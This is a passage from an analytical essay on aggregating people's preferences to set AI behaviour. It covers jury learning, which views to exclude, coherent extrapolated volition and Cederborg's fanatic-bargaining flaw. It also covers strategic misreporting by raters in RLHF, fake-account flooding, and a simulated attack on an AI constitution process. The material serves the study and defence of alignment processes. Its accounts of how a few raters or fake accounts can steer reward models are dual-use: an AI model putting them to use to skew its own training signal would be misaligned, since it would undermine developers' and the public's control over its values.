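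### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to choose whose judgment counts on a given question and applied it to software that labels online comments as toxic. Developers usually train such software on majority labels, but jury learning predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. The operator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and uses the median jury's result. The operator can also vary the jury with the subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

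Gordon and colleagues used 17,280 people's ratings of 107,620 comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, their jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. The standard model was much less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

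The researchers then asked content moderators to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. On average, these changed 13.6% of the software's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changes mostly affected contested comments. Two annotators disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose label changed, and 37% of the time about the rest.

Annotators in the original data were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, so they were about three-quarters non-White, compared with roughly 42% of the American population in the 2020 census. For the United States, at least, these juries went well beyond correcting the sample. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, but giving several racial categories similar numbers of seats overrepresents the smaller ones. Some also mentioned whether a group had relevant experience, had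 historically been harmed, or was targeted by the sample comments.

These reasons for giving a disadvantaged group extra influence are quite good ones for toxic comments. People who are often the target of abuse have more to lose from it and may recognise it sooner. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle would also give poorer people more power if stakes were measured by a theory that favours the worst-off, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't claim that this would be a good remedy for an unequal society. The case for extra influence is weaker when a trait is only loosely related to the question, or when a group's members disagree among themselves, as the raters in the study by Ali and colleagues often did.

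Gordon and colleagues model individuals partly so that one supposed group opinion does not stand in for everyone. But the jurors are still predictions. They don't hear one another's arguments, and the real annotators can't object to a verdict reached in their name. The operator also chooses the jury, and could leave out a relevant group or fill the seats with racists. The researchers recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting stakeholders challenge it, and warn that a platform might otherwise use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

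## Which views, if any, may be left out?

An operator who keeps racists off a simulated jury has to justify excluding them. The justification for an exclusion depends on whether it removes a person, a submitted statement, or a kind of preference. Suppose the panel of 100 is again considering a referendum on whether a minority keeps its residence permits. Of the 55 members of camp X, 11 want the assistant to write one-sided essays (option A) only because they hope the minority will suffer. Without that wish, they would rank option B, the essay with a note on the other side, above A.

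| What the organiser does | Option that beats all the others |
|---|---|
| Counts every ballot as cast | A |
| Deletes a hostile comment that one of the 11 wrote | A |
| Removes the 11 people | C |
| Keeps the 11 people but ignores their hostile wish | B |

Removing the 11 people means that C (both sides only) beats both A and B by 45 to 44. Ignoring only their hostile wish makes them supporters of B, which then beats A by 56 to 44 and C by 55 to 45. Deleting a comment doesn't change the result here because everyone still votes, but it would matter in a process like Anthropic's, which built its principles from participants' statements.

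### Nonsense and irrelevance

Nonsensical statements seem the safest to exclude, because nobody can vote sensibly on them. Huang and colleagues based their moderation criteria on existing guidelines for Polis, and where possible they rewrote badly phrased statements instead of deleting them. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

Rewriting helps people who write poorly, but it can change what they said. The original statement could also have covered an AI that helps one person harass another, whereas the new version protects only users. A moderator could reduce this risk by showing the new wording to the person who wrote the statement before anyone votes on it.

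Deciding which statements are irrelevant takes more judgment. Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should be up to date with all current events" because a constitution cannot supply a model with news, and they removed the statement about reporting crimes for a similar reason. Their test was whether training on a constitution could satisfy the request, and the answer changes with the technology. A model with a search engine can follow the news, and one that can send email can report a crime. A developer could keep such statements on a separate list for whoever can act on them, since they still show what people want.

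### Factual mistakes

Some people would rank the options differently if they knew the facts, like the member of camp Z who ranked D (decline) first because she misunderstood the law. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people express from their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He thought only true preferences should count.

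This gives the organiser a reason to correct the mistake and ask again rather than discard the ballot, since discarding it would treat the member as having no view. Once she knows the law, she might switch to C, or she might still prefer D because she thinks one-sided essays manipulate voters.

The organiser also needs to be sure of the facts. Anyone can check what the law says, but researchers may disagree about how much political essays change votes. An organiser who excluded everyone on the less popular side would be using moderation to settle that dispute. An organiser who corrects mistakes also has to correct them on every side.

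### Wishes that others fare badly

Harsanyi would exclude the wish of the 11 hostile members of camp X, although they are not mistaken about anything. He would also exclude other preferences based on sadism, envy or resentment. He argued that we give weight to other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, and his other preferences still count, as in the last row of the table.

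This is convincing when the motive is clear, but a ranking doesn't show motives. The 11 submit the same ballots as the other 44 members of camp X. An organiser would have to ask why they voted that way, and people who know that malice will reduce their influence can give other reasons. Resentment is also hard to tell apart from a sense of injustice. A tenant who hopes that her landlord loses money may be spiteful, or she may think he cheated her.

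In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin drew a broader distinction between personal preferences, about what someone gets for herself, and external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire swimmers. Dworkin thought counting those votes would count the swimmers' interests twice. He objected even when the external preference is generous, because a person's share then depends partly on how much others like her.

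The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in 1979 that the process counts each non-swimmer's preference once, like everybody else's. Hart seems right about the counting. But Dworkin's underlying worry still applies, because a group that others despise will tend to get less.

Filtering by Dworkin's distinction would exclude almost all of the panel's opinions about AI behaviour. The members are deciding what an assistant does when other people make requests. A member of camp Z wants it to refuse those people, and a member of camp X who never writes political essays wants it to help them. Both preferences are external. Only members who want an essay for themselves, or who fear being misled by one, have a personal stake in Dworkin's sense.

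The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a more modest kind of filtering in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences, so someone who is ashamed of her envy may not want it to count. Public discussion also filters out some preferences, because people tend to drop motives they can't defend in front of others. An advantage is that participants do much of the excluding themselves, but this doesn't filter out the malice of people who are proud of it or good at hiding it.

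### Denying others equal standing

Some people wish nobody harm but think that others count for less. A panel member might propose that the assistant answer political questions only when men ask them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls called people reasonable if they are willing to cooperate with others on fair terms as equals, and accept that careful thinkers will reach different conclusions about religion and morality. He argued that basic political principles must be justifiable to reasonable people. On his view, they need not be justifiable to someone who denies women equal standing. Rawls compared containing such doctrines to containing war and disease.

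Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that unreasonable citizens keep the ordinary benefits of citizenship, but that their rights don't protect the pursuit of unreasonable aims as such, and that a rule can be legitimate without being justifiable to them. Neither Rawls nor Quong proposes taking away their votes, so a developer who cites them when deleting a sexist's ballot goes further than they did.

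Estlund holds that political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He limits the requirement to qualified views because somebody will reject almost any justification. The definition of "qualified" must itself be acceptable to the qualified people, but a closed sect could easily meet that condition by declaring that only its own members are qualified, provided they all agree. Estlund concluded that consistency is not enough and that one definition has to be true. A developer who excludes views on this ground therefore has to defend a moral claim, and can't just appeal to the procedure.

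### The case against drawing a line

In the example, an organiser who wants option C can get it by disqualifying 11 people. She could do this without being dishonest, because she may find comments more hateful when she disagrees with them. When a panel is closely divided, borderline judgments about a tenth of its members can decide the result.

Past filters also removed views that most people now accept. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them. Excluding views that were widely found revolting would have worked no better. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a panel of that time could have excluded support for it as too offensive to consider.

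This history doesn't count against every filter, since a rule that excluded only denials of equal standing would have kept the abolitionists and removed the defenders of slavery. But the people in charge in 1836 would not have adopted that rule, or would have applied it only to white men. People who write moderation criteria today may have similar blind spots.

Excluding views can also make people seem to agree more than they do, as when removing camp Z made option B look unanimous. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could vote only on the quarter of statements that passed moderation, so the low polarisation the researchers measured does not reflect disputes about the rest. Many of the removed statements were duplicates or nonsense, so the effect may have been small. But when moderators remove offensive statements, they remove some of those most likely to divide people.

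### Published criteria, reasons and rights

Including every view also has drawbacks. Neuman notes that a discriminatory policy can be popular without being just, and that people may complain that a model built to resist prejudice fails to represent human values. If some exclusion is justified, there are ways to limit the power of the people who decide what to exclude.

Organizers can write the exclusion criteria before they see any submissions, as Huang and colleagues did, and publish them. Publishing each removed statement with the reason for its removal would also let outsiders check whether the removals fall mostly on one side. Applying the criteria still takes judgment, because people will disagree about what "hateful" covers, but published criteria make it harder to invent a ground for exclusion after seeing who is winning.

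Another approach is to exclude reasons but not people. All 100 panel members vote, but a developer drafting rules from their written explanations ignores any that appeal to malice. This protects everyone's standing as a participant, but the 11 hostile votes still count and can still make A win.

Fixed rights deal with that problem by limiting what a vote can decide. Dworkin relied on them because he thought that no practical voting system could separate personal from external preferences. He wanted rights to protect people from the decisions that prejudice is most likely to produce. A right might forbid the assistant to write material that incites hatred of the permit holders, whatever default the panel chooses. Everyone would still vote, and nobody would have to work out anyone's motives. The hard rules in OpenAI's Model Spec limit its models in a similar way, although the company chose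 those rules.

Rights protect people only from harms that somebody foresaw. Waldron also objects that people disagree about which rights there are. Even so, rights seem to protect against malice better than a filter on ballots does, because outsiders can inspect a list of forbidden results more easily than a series of judgments about motives.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed that a hypothetical AI powerful enough to reshape the world should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Under this proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, the AI should also take account of how people would influence one another as they matured, and act only where the resulting wishes agree.

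Extrapolation corrects for factual mistakes, much like Harsanyi's notion of true preferences. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B.

A hostile wish can be left out because it conflicts with the person's own standards. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, and claims that Steve is a danger to others. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he is acting from hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated volition, and programmers would not have to put hatred on a list of forbidden motives.

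Yudkowsky opposes building an AI that extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred. When programmers decide that compassion is good and hatred bad, they are using the same human judgment that the AI is supposed to extrapolate. He would rather have the AI work from everybody's judgment than from the programmers' guess about it.

#### Why everyone is included

Yudkowsky argues that the programmers have done nothing to deserve a larger say than anyone else. To find a fair principle, he asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side could expect the other to accept a rule that counts only its own people, but both might accept one that counts everyone. He also hopes this rule would give groups less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

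A later reference page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, extends the argument to people who have no power to object, such as young children and uncontacted tribes, because they will have to live in the future the AI creates. The page leaves out animals and the dead, because living people's extrapolated wishes could still protect or include them if that turned out to be right. Including animals from the start might be impossible to reverse, and nobody knows what an animal's extrapolated wishes would be.

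A commenter on the page disputes the claim that people would naturally settle on equal weight for every living person. Someone rich might propose weighting people by their current influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. This is a good objection to the idea that including everyone prevents conflict, but it doesn't show that including everyone is unfair.

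#### Why "no" is easier than "yes"

In Yudkowsky's original design, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one specific future. It should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might also counter a weak, confused one held by 60%.

The asymmetry reflects how unreliable long extrapolations are. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

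He gave the rule a lesser role in the same essay. If every change needed broad agreement, people might never escape the programmers' first design, because they would have to compromise even to drop the requirement itself. He concluded that the rule belonged in a world that people might choose later, and should be in the AI's starting instructions only if it didn't obstruct a move away from that first design.

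The asymmetry also requires people to agree on what counts as doing nothing. On the panel, camp Z could say "no" to writing the essay, and camp X could just as well say "no" to refusing a user's request.

#### What could go wrong

Including everyone is dangerous if many people would remain selfish even after extrapolation. Yudkowsky considers a case where 80% of humanity would remain selfish. This majority might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, or vote to exclude the other 20% from the process. He calls this "a real possibility".

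He nevertheless refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI's starting instructions, because he says he would get at least three rights wrong if he listed ten. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes would add such a bill themselves. In the meantime, he would let the programmers stop the AI but not edit its conclusions. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to review the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the outcome was unacceptable, they could start again from a different basis, but he would limit them to about three attempts because picking the best of many would amount to gerrymandering.

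Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard, in which the project's contributors, represented by their extrapolated wishes, vote to accept or reject the result for humanity. If they reject it, the AI calculates again, leaving out the parts of people that would disregard everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. The defence is that anyone willing to act without regard for others has no grounds to complain when others do the same. Like Harsanyi's proposal, this removes part of a person and keeps the rest. But it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that programmers deserve no special say.

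### How a few cruel people could gain power

An AI that considers everyone's wishes still needs a way to combine them when they conflict. Arbital suggests a "parliamentary model", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for weighing rival moral theories. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain before they vote. They must bargain as though a lottery would decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

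The imaginary lottery gives minorities something to trade. In Arbital's example, a small group that cares intensely about animals could use most of its influence to protect them, and would probably succeed, since few other people would gain much from hurting animals.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) argued that the same feature would give enormous power to people who want to hurt others. His argument runs as follows, using a figure of 1% for the hostile group:

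1. The 1% are fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise.
2. Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for that punishment. All the other delegates must treat it as having a 1% chance of happening.
3. The fanatics would give up this small chance in return for the near-certainty of a lesser punishment.
4. The other delegates accept if the lesser punishment is better for the people they represent than the gamble. Nearly everybody then votes for the lesser punishment.

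Suppose a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, and getting nothing is worth 0. The table gives the value of the gamble for different punishments and different numbers of fanatics.

| Value of the worst punishment | Gamble with 1% fanatics | Gamble with 0.1% fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | −0.001 |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | −9.00 |

If 1% of people are fanatics and the punishment is worth −100, ordinary people would do better to give up the whole good future than to face the gamble. If the AI can devise a punishment worth −10,000, ordinary people's delegates will agree to almost anything better than −99. The lesser punishment can therefore be arbitrarily bad, provided the AI can think of a much worse one.

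The fanatics' threat is empty, because the other 99% would easily win an ordinary vote. The majority's delegates give in only because the rules make them bargain as though the lottery were real. But without the lottery, a majority could again harm a minority, which the lottery was meant to prevent. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg considers an AI that always picks the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. If a united 51% thought it would be mildly pleasant to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, the AI would hurt them that much.

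Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's main point in a 2023 note on the Arbital page, agreeing that it was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from an imaginary lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

The problem can arise even when the fanatics aren't extreme. Cederborg imagines a man who demands that others be punished but would drop the demand in return for extra resources. The more hateful he is, the more he can get. Other rules that favour people with strong objections may have a similar weakness. Under maximin, for example, someone who was miserable unless others suffered could be the worst-off person under every decent option, and so could determine the result.

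### Cederborg's repair and the replies

Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to consider a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of its being considered. The fanatics still have delegates, who can bargain about anything except hurting people, so the fanatics can no longer use that as a threat. This filter is narrower than Dworkin's because it keeps generous preferences about others.

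In the LessWrong discussion of Cederborg's post, one commenter thinks the repair is unnecessary and asks why designers shouldn't just exclude fanatics, whose preferences the commenter considers objectively bad. Excluding people can make it harder to agree on what the AI should do, and might even start a war, but the commenter thinks fanatics are too unpopular for this to matter. The commenter also doubts that anyone would still endorse eternal torture after careful reflection, and argues that true fanatics are too rare to have much influence.

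The rarity of fanatics gives less protection than it appears to, because a tenth as many have roughly the same effect if the AI can devise a punishment ten times as bad, as the table shows. Cederborg also replies that removing religious fanatics would not remove the incentive. Whatever group the AI consults, this way of bargaining gives the most extra influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others.

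The commenter's point about reflection is stronger. If extrapolation led every Fred to reject his own hatred, no fanatics would be left to bargain. But nobody knows whether it would, and Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that most people might stay selfish.

Another commenter argues that a well-designed process should never reward threats to inflict harm. This deters people who make threats only to get a better deal, since their threats would gain them nothing. But the fanatics in the example would want the punishment even if nobody offered them anything to give it up, so a process has to ignore the wish itself, as Cederborg's rule does.

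The rule is harder to apply to ordinary disagreements. A fanatic might sincerely claim that punishment saves souls, and so expresses concern for the victim's well-being. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading would exclude this. But common sense helps less in deciding whom a preference is about. A wish to stop a thief is about the thief, who would not approve of it, and it need not express concern for his welfare. An AI that followed the rule literally would ignore this wish.

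The panel's question raises the same difficulty. Camp Z wants the assistant to refuse requests for one-sided essays. The rule lets this preference in if it is about protecting voters, but if it is about the users who make the requests, the rule excludes it unless it counts as concern for them.

Cederborg acknowledges that it will often be unclear whether a design gives people enough influence over the preferences that concern them. He considers this influence necessary but far from sufficient for a safe design, and would use the condition mainly to reject designs that clearly fail it.

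## Can a small organised group steer the result?

The fanatics in Cederborg's example sincerely want what they demand, but a group can also gain influence by reporting views it doesn't hold or pretending to be larger than it is. Suppose ten people rate a behaviour from 0 to 10. Nine give it 5, and the tenth thinks it deserves 7. If he reports 7, the mean is 5.2. If he reports 10, the mean is 5.5, which is closer to what he wants. The median is 5 in both cases.

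People can exploit the method only if they know how the organisers combine the ratings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. A developer that publishes its rule so that outsiders can check it therefore also helps people who want to manipulate it.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that involve no randomness, accept any ranking and can select at least three different options. It shows that the only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, which always pick the same person's favourite.

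The theorem shows only that a voter can gain by misreporting in some situation, which may be rare or hard to spot. The panel of 100 is in such a situation. B wins under the Borda count, but the 35 members of camp Y prefer C, and their honest ranking is C, B, D, A. Some of them could report C, D, A, B instead to lower B's score.

| Members of camp Y who lie | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
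| 0 | 165 | 190 | 180 | 65 | B |
| 6 | 171 | 178 | 180 | 71 | C |
| 35 | 200 | 120 | 180 | 100 | A |

Six people out of 100 can change the result by lying about their preferences. But if everyone in camp Y tells the same lie, the winner is A, the option they like least. An organised group can limit the lie to six people, while too many may tell it if they act separately. A milder lie, which only swaps B and D, takes 11 people and doesn't risk making A win. Under ideal conditions, an ordinary reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts, so the same six raters could make it score C above B.

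### The median and its cost

The theorem assumes that people may hold any ranking. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered options that lie along a line, as the panel's four do, with each person liking an option less the further it is from their favourite. If people report only their favourites, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof.

Hao and Duan (2026) note in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that the median also resists manipulation by groups. The median moves right only if someone whose favourite is at the median or to its left reports a point to its right, and that person then gets a worse result. People already on the right gain nothing by reporting a point further right.

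Moulin proved that every strategyproof rule in this setting that treats voters equally, and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, is a median of the voters' ballots and some fixed ballots, which must be fewer than the voters. On the panel, the plain median is A, the favourite of 55 people. If the developer adds 11 fixed ballots for B, the middle ballot of the 111 is for B, so B wins. Voters still can't gain by lying. The developer has in effect raised the support A needs from 51 people to 56, so fixed ballots protect a minority much as a supermajority rule does. Somebody has to choose which option the fixed ballots favour.

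The median resists exaggeration because it does not depend on how far ratings are from the middle. For the same reason, it does not reflect how strongly people sincerely feel, so a minority cannot move it by caring more. If six of ten people rate a behaviour 5, the median is 5 whether the other four honestly rate it 6 or 10. The mean would be 5.4 in the first case and 7 in the second.

Averaging can serve a minority better than majority voting, even when people lie. Renault and Trannoy found in *Protecting Minorities through Voting Rules* that voters typically take extreme positions when the result is an average. Their later paper, *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (2005), showed that averaging still brings the result closer to a minority's wishes than majority voting does if the minority has enough weight, or if the majority's choice is bad enough for it. For example,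 if six people want 0 and four want 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, the median is 0 and the mean is 4. The six can't pull the mean lower because they can't report less than 0. If they wanted 5 instead, they could each report about 1.7, which would make the mean 5 even with the other four reporting 10.

One compromise is to drop the highest and lowest ratings and average the rest. Moderate trimming of this kind can reduce a minority's influence without making anyone more honest. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, showed mathematically and in an experiment that people keep exaggerating except at the most extreme levels of trimming. Trimming also brought the results closer to the median voter's favourite.

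### Strategic raters in preference training

Training a model on people's comparisons is harder to protect from manipulation than a vote on a single scale, because answers differ in many ways. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer who estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then trains the model to maximise the total value across raters.

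One of their examples has two raters and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first rater values only detail and the second only warmth. One answer has 0.5 units of each, so it is worth 0.5 to each rater. Another has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The first answer has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, warmth cancels out of the total and the second answer wins. The first rater then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing.

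In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, really cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, can be manipulated.

Complete protection has a high price. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to argue that a strategyproof training method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two behaviours. With k raters, it may then deliver only 1/k of the best achievable total, or 1% with 100 raters. They propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

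1. Estimate each rater's weights for the features separately.
2. Work out the range of weights consistent with that rater's choices.
3. Take the median across raters for each feature.
4. Choose the behaviour that does best when the medians take their least favourable values within those ranges.

The most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons, and roughly halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. With enough raters and comparisons, the result approaches the best total. These theoretical results assume that the developer can adjust each feature independently and that the median approaches the mean as raters are added. The second assumption fails on a panel split 55 to 45 between opposite weights, because the median stays at the majority's weight while the mean falls between the two.

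Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a wider range of strategyproof methods under different assumptions, though these methods can also do very badly in the worst case. They ignore errors in estimating preferences, treat each request as a choice between two answers, and assume that a person's gains from separate requests add up. A developer can then count only which answer each person prefers and ignore how strongly they prefer it, so nobody gains by exaggerating. For instance, the chatbot could pick a person at random for each request and give the answer that person prefers.

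This has the same drawback as the median. A large majority with a faint preference can override a few people with an intense one, with no limit on the share of total welfare that may be lost. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in four sets of real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, because none of them had this pattern. However, some of those 2,387 people were still worse off than if the chatbot had picked answers at random. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum would fix that, but if the developer calculates the minimum from people's reports, people again have a reason to exaggerate.

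Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary reward training is strategyproof in an idealised case where the chatbot's choices mirror the raters' split, so an answer that 55% prefer wins about 55% of the time. But developers usually push a chatbot much harder towards the top-scoring answer. Raters can then gain by changing which answer comes top, as in the example of the six raters.

For questions of fact, a developer can check reports afterwards. Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a platform's combined forecast. Their system, designed for questions such as whether a road is congested, gives more weight to workers whose reports later match data from road sensors. They prove that workers then do best by reporting truthfully, and that the system's average shortfall against the most accurate worker shrinks towards zero. With the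 median, the shortfall does not shrink towards zero, because the most accurate worker never gets full credit. This method can't be used for questions of value, such as whether an assistant ought to write one-sided essays, because no sensor data can establish the right answer.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can draw out truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answer. These might work on raters who mainly want the money, but campaigners who badly want one-sided essays could forgo the payment.

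### Fake accounts and flooding

The guarantees above assume that each person votes once. If camp Y creates 11 fake accounts that vote for C, the median moves from A to C. The developer's fixed ballots for B also number 11, but the developer can announce them in advance and defend them.

A small group can flood an open consultation with fake comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments in a 2017 US consultation on rules for internet providers were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million of the fake comments, and one college student on the other side submitted about 7.7 million.

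Rules that protect minorities can also protect groups of fake accounts. Suppose ten fake accounts disagree with every statement in a Polis conversation, and the software recognises them as a group. Their smoothed rate of agreement is 1/12, so no statement can score above 0.083, far below Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723. In a conversation of a thousand people, the software would probably merge ten accounts into a larger group, but it might give a few hundred their own. The proportional veto core is more resistant because a group's blocking power depends on its size. Camp X would need 81 fake accounts to block B. Instead of adding voters, attackers can submit many near-copies of an answer, which can shift what a reward model learns.

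Inviting a sample of people is safer than letting anyone join, though it doesn't remove the problem. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, give false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work. Anthropic's screening also relied on people's own answers.

### A simulated attack on an AI constitution

Beltoft and colleagues tested their proposed process for a national AI constitution in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers hold 25 of the committee's seats, and citizens chosen by lot hold the rest. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens propose provisions and 50 review existing ones. A reviewer can claim that a provision is genuinely disputed. The committee handles 20 proposals and claims per round, and a proposal passes if at least half the members support it.

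Each provision is either harmful or not. Honest committee members judge this correctly 85% of the time, while bad actors vote for harmful provisions 95% of the time. A run succeeds if no more than 10% of the adopted provisions are harmful. The table gives the largest share of bad citizens at which at least 95% of runs succeeded.

| Attack | Bad citizens tolerated |
|---|---|
| Proposing harmful provisions | 55% |
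| Half the attackers using each method | 65% |
| Flooding the committee with claims of dissent | 80% |

With 60% bad actors proposing harmful provisions, 27% of runs failed, although only 2% of the adopted provisions were harmful in the median run. One likely reason is that the committee keeps the same members throughout, so an unlucky draw affects the whole run.

Flooding looks less dangerous partly because an attack's success depends only on how many harmful provisions get in, while flooding mainly delays good ones. Averaged over all shares of bad actors, 40% of harmless proposals made it into the constitution under flooding, compared with 67% under the other attack. The committee also recognised only 46% of genuine disputes, compared with 83%, because false claims crowded out real ones. Even with no attackers, a backlog of 465 items built up, since 20 proposals a round use all of the committee's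 capacity, leaving none for claims.

The developers' seats provide much of the protection. The results below are for cases where at least 75% of citizens were bad actors using mixed attacks.

| Committee seats held by developers | Harmless share of adopted provisions (median) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

This protection depends partly on the simulation's assumption that every developer is honest. Under the simulation's probabilities, a harmful proposal is more likely than not to pass once the committee has 22 bad members. To reach that number, attackers need 22 of the 25 citizen seats if the other 25 members are honest developers, but 22 of all 50 seats if there are no developers. If the developers had bad intentions, however, their 25 votes alone would be enough to pass any proposal. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that reserving 75%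 of the seats for trusted members reduces citizens' real power.

The simulated attackers also act independently, and each citizen is equally likely to make a proposal. A tolerance of 55% is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a small group coordinated and submitted hundreds of proposals. In a dispute about values, people would also disagree about which provisions were harmful.

### Telling an outlier from an attacker

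A sincere outlier and an attacker can submit identical ballots, so organisers need other evidence to tell them apart. Checking whether people agree with their own earlier answers will catch carelessness, but not a disciplined attacker who answers consistently. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a test for anonymous users, who can't be vetted like hired raters. The developer shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to people who prefer the better model's answers. An attacker could pass by answering honestly on every topic except the one they want to influence, while someone who sincerely dislikes the better model's style would fail.

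Signs of coordination, such as identical wording or a burst of new accounts, are useful but ambiguous, because a church or trade union may encourage its members to take part and suggest what to write. That is ordinary political organising, and the members' votes should count. Those running the process should investigate whether each account belongs to a separate, eligible person, which they can do without judging the opinion.

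Filtering by opinion would remove many sincere people, because attackers are usually rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts belong to attackers, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It removes 18 attackers and 49 sincere participants. If those 49 all come from a minority of 100, the minority loses almost half its votes. Filters can also change results substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm on 18.6% of prompts, although that filter targeted unreliable answers rather than attacks.

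Undetected attackers can do more damage under some rules than others. If all 20 report 10 instead of 5, they raise the mean of 1,000 ratings by 0.1 and probably leave the median unchanged. In a vote that would otherwise split 505 to 495, they could decide the outcome. Organisers can safely keep doubtful ballots where a few people have little influence. Where a few people can block or decide the result, verifying identities before voting is better than deleting ballots afterwards, when the organisers know whom each deletion would help. If doubts remain, they can publish the count with and without the disputed accounts.

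## Must the process settle on one answer?

Whichever rule the developer picks, the panel of 100 gets a single default, and some of its members would have preferred another. The developer could satisfy some of those members by offering more than one default. Conitzer and colleagues point out that when a group disagrees sharply about restaurants, it can split up and eat in two places. Similarly, a developer could build several AI systems, or one system with several settings. It could divide people in advance, for example by country, or collect everyone's views first and group people based on them.

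### Letting users choose

OpenAI's Model Spec leaves many choices to the user. Some defaults, such as tone, can shift with hints in the conversation, while others, such as objectivity, change only if the user explicitly asks. OpenAI expects AI to become as basic to society as the internet, so it says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary.

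Letting each user choose would have worked well for the "least scary" principle in Anthropic's public constitution. People who dislike frightening answers could keep the default, and someone who wanted a ghost story could ask for one without affecting anyone else.

Letting each user choose works badly for the panel's question, because voters can't avoid a campaign's one-sided essays by changing their own settings. Members of camp Z could make their own assistants decline, but a campaign could still pick A, so free choice is little better for camp Z than adopting A for everyone.

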